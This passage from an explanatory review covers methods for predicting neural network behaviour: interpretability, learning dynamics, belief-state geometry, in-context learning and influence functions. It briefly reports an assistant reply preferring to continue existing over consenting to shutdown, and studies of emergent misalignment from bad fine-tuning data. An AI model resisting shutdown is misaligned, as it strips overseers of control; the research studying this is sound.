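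It was the best predictor in eight of ten out-of-distribution tests. When the currency was changed, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.856. The model's confidence scored at most 0.631. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) scored 0.627 using the last token of the prompt.

Most of that advantage comes from the simulation, and the rest comes from the choice of activations. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the causal activations they had located, it scored 0.693, compared with the earlier 0.627. In another test, with longer prompts, the model's confidence did better than the simulation, at 0.931 against 0.860.

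The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which inputs one model will get wrong, on tasks where the right answer is known and the change to the prompt shouldn't affect it. Li and colleagues predict which of two rules a newly trained network has adopted, when both fit the training data. An attention head can help distinguish networks that have adopted different rules without being the best place to look for errors within one network.

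Huang and colleagues make the more general claim that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. The question-forming networks are evidence against this, since ablating their predictive heads did almost nothing, although those heads predicted behaviour only modestly well. The sign-matching heads are a less clear counterexample because they do affect the output, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Huang and colleagues also found that a feature's causal importance isn't enough to make it a good predictor. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

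Their method also needs a proposed algorithm, usually one supplied by a person. On a broad multiple-choice exam, they knew only that the model must select and output an option, and on familiar prompts the causal methods had no clear advantage over the model's confidence. For the parentheses networks, we would need to propose Nested before we could test for it, and someone who had thought only of Equal-Count and Nested would have missed the first-bracket rule.

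### Dictionary features depend on data

Researchers must also choose which parts of a network to study. Neurons are an obvious choice, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the AI company Anthropic (2023) judged them a poor unit for human understanding. The main alternative was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions in the first network's activations. It approximates each list of activations x as

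x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where b is a fixed offset, the dᵢ are the learned directions, called features, and the fᵢ(x) say how strongly each one is present. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ(x) at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

However, this training uses activations collected from a particular body of text. Suppose a model has an internal direction that matters only when it refuses a dangerous request. If the text contains no such requests, including that direction in the dictionary would not reduce the error, so the dictionary can leave it out even if the weights fully determine how the model refuses. Similarly, the data in the linear regression example left the third weight undetermined because the third feature was always zero. This is a serious problem for predicting OOD behaviour, because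 the missing features are likely to be the ones that unfamiliar inputs activate.

Li and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice, including a 2024 case study of refusal by Kissane and others, which found that dictionaries depend heavily on the data they are trained on. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so the data don't fully determine the dictionary. Using more varied text should help with the dependence on data, but researchers still have to guess which kinds of input will matter.

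### Parameter decomposition and the return to neurons

In 2026, several groups tried to work more directly with the network's own parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, split up the weights. They argue that a dictionary-style approximation computes differently from the original network, which makes it hard to predict from the approximation what the network will do on another distribution.

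One method writes each weight matrix as an exact sum of simple pieces and a small remainder. Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output. A separate network estimates which pieces matter for each token. Training then ablates the pieces estimated not to matter, fully or partly, in combinations chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. If the output barely changes, there is good reason to think that the remaining pieces produce it.

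Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and used the result to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. The edit tests a prediction about changed weights, not about new inputs. The pieces must add up to the real weights, so they can't leave anything out, as a dictionary can, but how the method divides the weights still depends on the inputs used for the ablations.

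Other researchers returned to studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those traced through dictionary features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

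In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer an explanation for the earlier pessimism. Past work mostly examined what makes a neuron activate, whereas they also examined what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

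A large model can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. Keeping about 8% of the neurons in selected parts of one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

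Neurons have an advantage over dictionary features for OOD prediction because the network's weights define them, without a second training set. But Shone and Dunlap cite earlier findings that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset used to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate novel behaviour in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate for that text and still omit what the neuron does in those situations.

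Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that the team needs to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which is a question about the training data as well as the weights.

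## What can the statistics of the training data predict?

Anyone who knows the training distribution can predict some things about a network before training it. For networks without nonlinear operations, a formula gives the order in which the network will learn the patterns in its data, and how long each will take. For large language models, the predictions are much rougher, but they still give some indication of where errors will occur.

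### Networks learn strong correlations first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operation between them. With two weight matrices, the output is f(x) = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the extra layer changes how the network learns but not what it can represent.

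With squared error, the gradient depends on the training examples only through two sums, Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ (how the input features vary together) and Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ (how the targets vary with the inputs). Saxe and colleagues assume the first is the identity matrix, which preprocessing can arrange, and split the second into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with a target pattern and has a strength s, which measures how strongly the two go together. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

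Consider one mode. Let a be the weight from its input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. This is the product model θ₁θ₂x again, with s as the target. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the step size. If the weights start small, a and b soon become nearly equal. Write u = ab. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab), and setting a = b turns this into

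τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Integrating from a starting value u₀ gives the time needed to reach u:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

The learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength s, because s divides the whole expression and otherwise appears only inside the logarithm.

If u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45.

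| Time | Strong mode learned (s = 4) | Weak mode learned (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% |

If training stops at time 2, the network has learned one pattern almost completely and has barely started on the other. Each mode stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, because its growth rate is proportional to its current size, u.

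The order in which a network learns the modes depends on its depth as well as on the data. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode starting from zero would reach half its final strength at the same time, regardless of s.

If the hidden layer has room for every mode, the network eventually learns them all, so the theory predicts the order of learning but no difference in the end result. If the hidden layer has only N units, the only stable solution keeps the N strongest modes, so the data also determine which modes the network never learns.

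The formula assumes starting weights that keep the modes from interfering, but it was also a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights. It roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to a similar progression in small language models, which first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later induction and how to match nested brackets. The resemblance is suggestive, but the formula does not give learning times for those models.

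### Predicting the shape of the activations

Researchers can also use the process that generates the data to predict how a network will arrange its activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used hidden Markov models, which are processes with a hidden state. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities.

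Their simplest example is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats these three steps forever. Its hidden states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, are named for what the process will emit next. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading partway through has to work out which step the process has reached. Their belief is a list of three probabilities, one per state, which all start at one third.

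Suppose the first token is 1. It can't have come from S₀. It would certainly have come out of S₁, but only half the time out of S_R, so S₁ is twice as likely to have been the state. After S₁ the process moves to S_R, and after S_R it moves to S₀. The new belief is therefore two thirds on S_R and one third on S₀. Continuing in this way gives:

| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
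|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `1` | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| `10` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| `101` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if η is the current belief and the reader sees token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ lists, for each pair of states, the probability that the process emits x and moves from one to the other.

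Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty. The beliefs after `10` and after `101` are at different points, although both give a 50% chance that the next token is 0. After `10`, the next two tokens cannot both be 0, while after `101` there is a 50% chance that they are. A network that treated the two texts alike would predict the next token correctly but get the one after it wrong, so Shai and colleagues expected a network trained only on next-token prediction to keep track of the whole belief.

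Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the three belief probabilities. The map's outputs formed the same fractal, even on held-out inputs when they fitted the map to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every point to the centre, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

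Another process emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state give the same next-token probabilities, so the final layer doesn't need to distinguish them. Shai and colleagues found the geometry of the beliefs when they combined all the layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between beliefs explained distances in the network's representation much better (R² = 0.95) than distances between next-token predictions did (R² = 0.31).

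A network must carry this information to predict well, but it need not store it in a form that a linear map can recover. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation. The data alone therefore don't guarantee a linear representation, although training tends to produce one.

### From beliefs to mechanisms

The belief rule works through a text one token at a time, whereas an attention head combines earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) changes the equations to allow for this. Each earlier token makes a separate correction to the starting belief, and the head adds up the corrections. For Mess3, the theory predicts that attention should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is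 the probability of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one. With x = 0.15, each position should get 55% as much attention as the one after it. The trained network's attention closely followed this pattern, and its activations between the attention layer and the MLP formed the fractal that the constrained equations imply, which differs from that of the original rule. The researchers had therefore used the data and the network's design to predict a mechanism that they then found by inspecting the network.

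A network trained on a process with several independent parts could store one belief over all their joint states or a separate belief about each part. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using five independent three-state processes and giving each combination of outputs a single token, so the tokens didn't reveal the five parts. A belief over all 3⁵ = 243 joint states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 11 dimensions for 95% of the variation in its activations, even though a larger version had room for all 242.

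They then replaced some tokens with random ones. Someone reading the sequence can't tell which tokens are noise, so beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and storing them separately loses information that would help prediction. The networks' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions early in training, and expanded later if the noise was strong enough. We would have wrongly predicted the early stage from optimal prediction alone. Explaining it also requires an inductive bias towards representing the parts separately.

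The 2024 experiments showed that the beliefs were present, but not that the network used them. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network uses its beliefs, with training data from two simulated agents responding to each other. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. As a result, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The intervention did not work for every process they tried.

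Evidence from real language models is much weaker, because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text or can calculate the predicted shape in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and selected 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three random comparison groups. Levinson also tested the effect of pushing activations towards particular corners. Only one of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, had a positive result in this test as well, and the comparison groups' scores were not much lower.

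The theory also can't predict how a network will respond to text that could never appear in its training data. The repeating process, for example, can never produce `000`. After `00`, the reader is certain that a 1 comes next, so another 0 makes the update rule divide zero by zero. The reader's belief is then undefined, but a trained network will still output something. As with `())(` in the parentheses task, the training distribution doesn't determine that output. To predict it, we need to know which kind of solution the data favour.

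### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

In-context learning is a useful case because a network that learns from its prompt can handle tasks absent from training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for properties of the data that produce this ability (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for a matching character earlier in the sequence.

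Chan and colleagues separated these strategies with two tests. The first used new characters, with labels reassigned for each sequence, so only the context could help. The second used familiar characters, but the final one had no match in the context, so only memory could help.

In-context learning required the data to be bursty, meaning that items appear in clusters, and to contain many rare classes. In a bursty sequence, the final character's class appeared three times in the context. Increasing either the burstiness or the number of classes improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Networks did well on tests of both when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, so that the second most common class appeared about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern.

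Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same data, so these statistics favour in-context learning only when the network has a suitable architecture.

### How many tasks before a general method wins?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured a similar transition. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights w. The prompt contained noisy examples of y = w·x, and the transformer had to predict y for the next x. They trained the transformer on M different tasks and tested it on new ones.

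Two ideal methods serve as comparisons. The memorising method averages the M training tasks, giving more influence to those that better fit the examples in the prompt. The general method is ridge regression on those examples. Suppose each task has a single weight, which was either 1 or 3 in training, and the prompt's examples come from a task with weight 5. As the number of examples grows, the memorising method's estimate approaches 3 and ridge regression's approaches 5.

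With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and failed on new tasks. This changed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). More examples of the same tasks brought the networks closer to memorising below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

The memorising method has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for every value of M. Above the threshold, the networks did well on new tasks because they did not fully minimise their training loss. Predicting their behaviour from the best possible solution for the training data would therefore have given the wrong answer. The threshold depends on the network's architecture and training as well as the data. Stronger weight decay lowered it, and more layers or wider embeddings raised it.

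*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models a transformer's outputs as a weighted average of the two methods' predictions. Each method's share depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is, and the shares shift as training continues. Using three fitted parameters and none of the network's weights, this formula almost perfectly matched transformers' outputs throughout training in three kinds of task. It also reproduces a pattern in which a network first generalises to new tasks and later loses that ability as it memorises.

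Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, removed the fitted parameters for one simple kind of data. There are D topics, each a probability distribution over K words. A document is T words drawn at random from one topic, and the training set has N documents. A general method estimates the probability of a word after t words of a document as

(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + K).

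With 32 words in the vocabulary, a word that appeared three times among the first eight words gets a probability of 4/40, or 10%. This method works equally well for a topic that training never included. The specialised method instead stores all D topics, identifies which one the document comes from and uses that topic's stored probabilities.

Storing the topics means estimating about DK numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen show that an ideal learner's remaining error is about DK/(2NT), so specialising requires more training words than numbers to estimate. The general method is one of a family of simple rules with K² parameters, and the amount of data needed to find it does not depend on D. When there are many topics, a network should therefore find the general method first. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, specialisation should begin at around 128 documents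 (512 × 32 / 128).

One-layer transformers closely matched both predictions. Once the training set passed the second scale, adding more data from the same topics continued to lower their loss on those topics but raised their loss on new ones.

This seems to contradict Raventós and colleagues, who found that more data improved performance on new tasks once training included enough tasks. Limited capacity probably explains the difference. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that general behaviour must eventually give way to memorisation unless something limits the network's parameters or training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence of such a limit in small transformers trained on sequences from K different random processes. With few processes, the networks memorised them, and with an intermediate number, they generalised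 for a time before memorising. With many, they continued to generalise, apparently because they could not store and retrieve so many processes. Gibson and colleagues found that different circuits carried out the two strategies, and that the general one used an induction head.

The number of training tasks may also be too crude a measure of their diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon et al., 2026) instead measures how many non-overlapping directions the tasks cover, and uses this to explain why in-context learning appears to work out of distribution in a simplified transformer.

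### New combinations of familiar things

Diversity can also help a network to recombine what it has learned. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to fill in missing words in descriptions of pictures of coloured cubes, cylinders and spheres. They left some combinations of colour and shape out of the training data, then tested the network on those combinations.

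With eight colours in training, the network correctly named almost none of the shapes in the new combinations, although guessing would have got a third of them right. It had apparently learned to use colour as a clue to shape. If red objects in training are never cubes, a network that relies on that pattern will get every red cube wrong. More training pictures with the same eight colours made the results slightly worse.

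With 216 colours, accuracy on the new combinations rose by more than 85 percentage points, and a network trained on a quarter of the pictures still easily beat the eight-colour network. Limiting each picture to three colours, or randomly shifting the hues, raised accuracy by up to about 15 points. Across datasets, networks generalised better when colour and shape had lower mutual information, meaning that knowing one revealed less about the other. A developer can measure mutual information before training, but only after deciding which attributes the network should treat separately.

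In language, the relevant property of the data may be the kinds of sentence it contains. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) returned to Li and colleagues' question-forming task, in which a network can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's. Sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", pushed networks towards the main-clause rule. Intermediate mixtures of sentence types led to different rules with different random seeds, and to unstable behaviour during training. For such mixtures, we can predict from the data that the outcome will be uncertain, but not which rule a network will learn.

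### Predicting a language model's errors from probability

Nobody can write down the process that generated a large language model's training data, but researchers can estimate how common a task or a piece of text is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that training a model to predict internet text should make it more accurate on common tasks and on questions whose correct answers are probable text. They expected the answer's probability to affect accuracy even in tasks such as decoding a cipher, where it has no bearing on which answer is correct. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

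In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was probable. It also tended to use less reasoning in those cases.

Both models are far behind those of 2026, so the percentages don't show how often a current model fails. The prediction about which problems are harder could still hold, but it gets harder to test as accuracy approaches 100% and there are fewer errors to compare. Given the results for o1, researchers could also compare how much reasoning a model needs for common and rare tasks, since that might differ even when all the answers are correct.

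## Which training examples are responsible for a behaviour?

The probability of a task or a text can help predict where a language model will make errors, but it doesn't identify the documents that led the model to a particular answer. The obvious test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this takes one training run per document. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model, without retraining. They come from a 1974 paper by the statistician Frank Hampel, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017.

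### The effect of one example

Suppose training has found the weights w that minimise the average loss L(w) over N examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(w) + εℓ(z, w), where ℓ(z, w) is the loss on z. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇L(w) + ε∇ℓ(z, w) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 we get

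H(dw/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, w) = 0,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of L. Solving for dw/dε shows how the weights move. The chain rule then gives the effect on any output f(w), such as the log-probability of an answer:

df/dε = −∇f(w)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w).

The three factors have separate roles:

- **∇ℓ(z, w)** is the slope of the loss on z. The weights must move against this slope to fit z better.
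- **H⁻¹** determines how far they move. Where L curves steeply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so they move only a little. Where L is nearly flat, they move further.
- **∇f(w)** is the change in the output as the weights move.

Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

In a simple case, the model has one weight, w, and predicts wx, and the loss on an example is ½(wx − y)². The three training examples are A (x = 1, y = 3), B (x = 1, y = 1) and C (x = 2, y = 4). The best weight is 2, which fits C exactly but gives a prediction 1 too low for A and 1 too high for B. H is the average of x², which is 2.

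Let the output be the prediction at x = 10, currently 20. Its gradient is 10. The gradient of the loss on A is (2·1 − 3)·1 = −1, so A's influence is −10 · ½ · (−1) = 5. Removing A should therefore lower the prediction by 5/3, or about 1.67.

| Removed | New weight | New prediction | Real change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 18 | −2 | −1.67 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 10 | −10 | −1.67 |

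The estimate for A is slightly off because the formula is a straight-line approximation, which is accurate only for small changes, and A is a third of the data. The last row shows a more serious problem. Removing C alone does nothing, as the formula predicts. But C supplies most of the curvature, which limits how far the weight moves when A is removed. Removing A therefore has five times the effect when C is also gone, and the sum of the individual influences does not capture any of this increase.

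### Why large models need approximations

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single minimum of the loss. In the earlier linear regression example, the loss didn't depend on the third weight, so the curvature in that direction was zero and H had no inverse. Neural networks often have many solutions that fit equally well. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature at the stopping point can be negative.

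Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, follow earlier work in replacing H with G + λI. G is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights, which rules out negative curvature, and λ adds a little curvature in every direction. The inverse now exists, but the formula answers a different question. It estimates how the finished network would shift if we changed the weight of one example while penalising changes to the network's weights and to its outputs on the training data. A network retrained from scratch without the example could end up somewhere else. (Another version of influence avoids the inverse by measuring how outputs and losses vary together across nearby settings of the weights.)

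The other difficulty is that G is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's table from two smaller ones. One describes the layer's incoming activations and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have a million entries each, while the full table would have a trillion. EK-FAC then adjusts the curvature along each of the resulting directions to fit the network better.

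### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, though they considered only the MLP layers and searched only part of the training data. Before that, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters.

In one test, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with this exchange but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was a news report about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues suggest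 that such replies come from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

Even for the largest model, a training passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a training sentence that mentions the office before George Washington should help, while one that names Washington first should have almost no effect.

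"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" did not check its influence estimates by retraining, which would have taken too much compute. It compared them with a direct solution of a modified problem that penalises departures from the finished network, and only in models with up to 810 million parameters. EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method. The paper leaves open how well the modified problem reflects real training, and it expects influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

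### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to study how language models learn to reason. They asked each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line through two points. Ranking the whole training set for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

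For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that contained the answer. For the larger model, the figure was 30%. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The influential documents for these questions more often showed how to do that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one with a formula or code for calculating slopes.

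Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. This makes sense if the models learned a procedure they can apply to new numbers. Such a procedure would also explain how they can solve a problem whose answer never occurred in training.

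For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but ranked outside the top 500. This makes the procedural explanation more likely, but it doesn't rule out retrieval, because the sample might have missed rare documents that contain the answers.

They tested EK-FAC by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on encyclopedia text, they removed the 300 most influential passages and fine-tuned it again with five seeds. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 23.05, compared with 22.15 when they removed 300 random passages. In a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, removing influential examples also reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. These results support using EK-FAC to find useful examples,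 but they are not a direct test of its rankings for pretraining data.

### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence by differentiating through the whole sequence of training updates, working backwards from the final output. This avoids inverting a Hessian. An example used at step 10 changes the weights at step 11, which changes the gradients of every later example. The calculation includes these later effects, which the record of error signals in the dual form leaves out.

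MAGIC tested its predictions by removing random sets of training examples and retraining with the same starting weights and data order. With 1% of the data removed, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%, because the effect of removing data is not linear.

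These correlations apply to one training run. If we change the seed as well as the data, some of the difference between the two models comes from the seed, and no method can predict that part from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore distinguish between how this model would have behaved with different data and how a newly trained model would behave on average. In an underspecified pipeline, a document could matter a lot in one run and little in another, so we would have to repeat the calculation over several seeds to predict the average.

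The calculation for a single output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so it is impractical for large-scale pretraining or for answering many questions. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, so developers sometimes have to modify their usual one.

### Shared words and repeated facts

A high influence score can also reflect the wrong kind of similarity. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on made-up facts, so that they knew which documents taught each one. In one task, the documents described invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. An attribution method's recall was the share of the correct documents that it ranked at the top.

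With one document per fact, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.70 and TRAK, a faster approximation, about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell to 0.45 and TRAK's to below 0.1. When Yu and colleagues then added distractors (documents in the same format as the questions but about irrelevant functions), TRAK's recall fell to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout, but the task was easy for it because each function had a unique name.

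Part of the problem comes from the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99, this factor is only 0.01 for the token that states the fact, so less predictable words elsewhere in the document dominate the score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, the recall of a simple gradient comparison rose from 0.01 to 1.

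Removing the factor also helped on a separate benchmark, in which researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model with eight seeds. Deleting the documents that TRAK originally ranked highest reduced factual accuracy by 8%, while deleting those it ranked highest after the correction reduced it by 40%. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from how researchers calculated the scores rather than from the idea of influence itself.

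Pretraining is harder to test because there are usually many sources for the same knowledge. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence they could find with a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself") or a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data got a question right, the removed sentences had presumably taught it the answer, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the chosen property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

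A model may learn a grammatical rule from related constructions, so an example without the property isn't necessarily a mistake. Dai and others looked for such evidence in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai's team studied 15 grammatical phenomena and, for each one, removed the most influential training sentences that did not contain it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. Retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the training sets were small by current standards.

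These successes may not carry over to other settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

### Which data produced an internal concept?

If a method puts too much emphasis on the words of one answer, an alternative is to ask about something inside the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept. The team, led from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, replaces the output f with the strength of the concept, v·a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a test prompt x. The influence of a training example z is then

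−∇(v·a(x))ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w).

They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, one each for misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed some, and retrained. Another language model then scored how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

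Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Keeping only the most influential examples raised the score. Kowal and colleagues reported that Qwen scored about 1 when trained on the full insecure code dataset and about 10 when trained on a small, highly ranked subset. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from a small part of the data.

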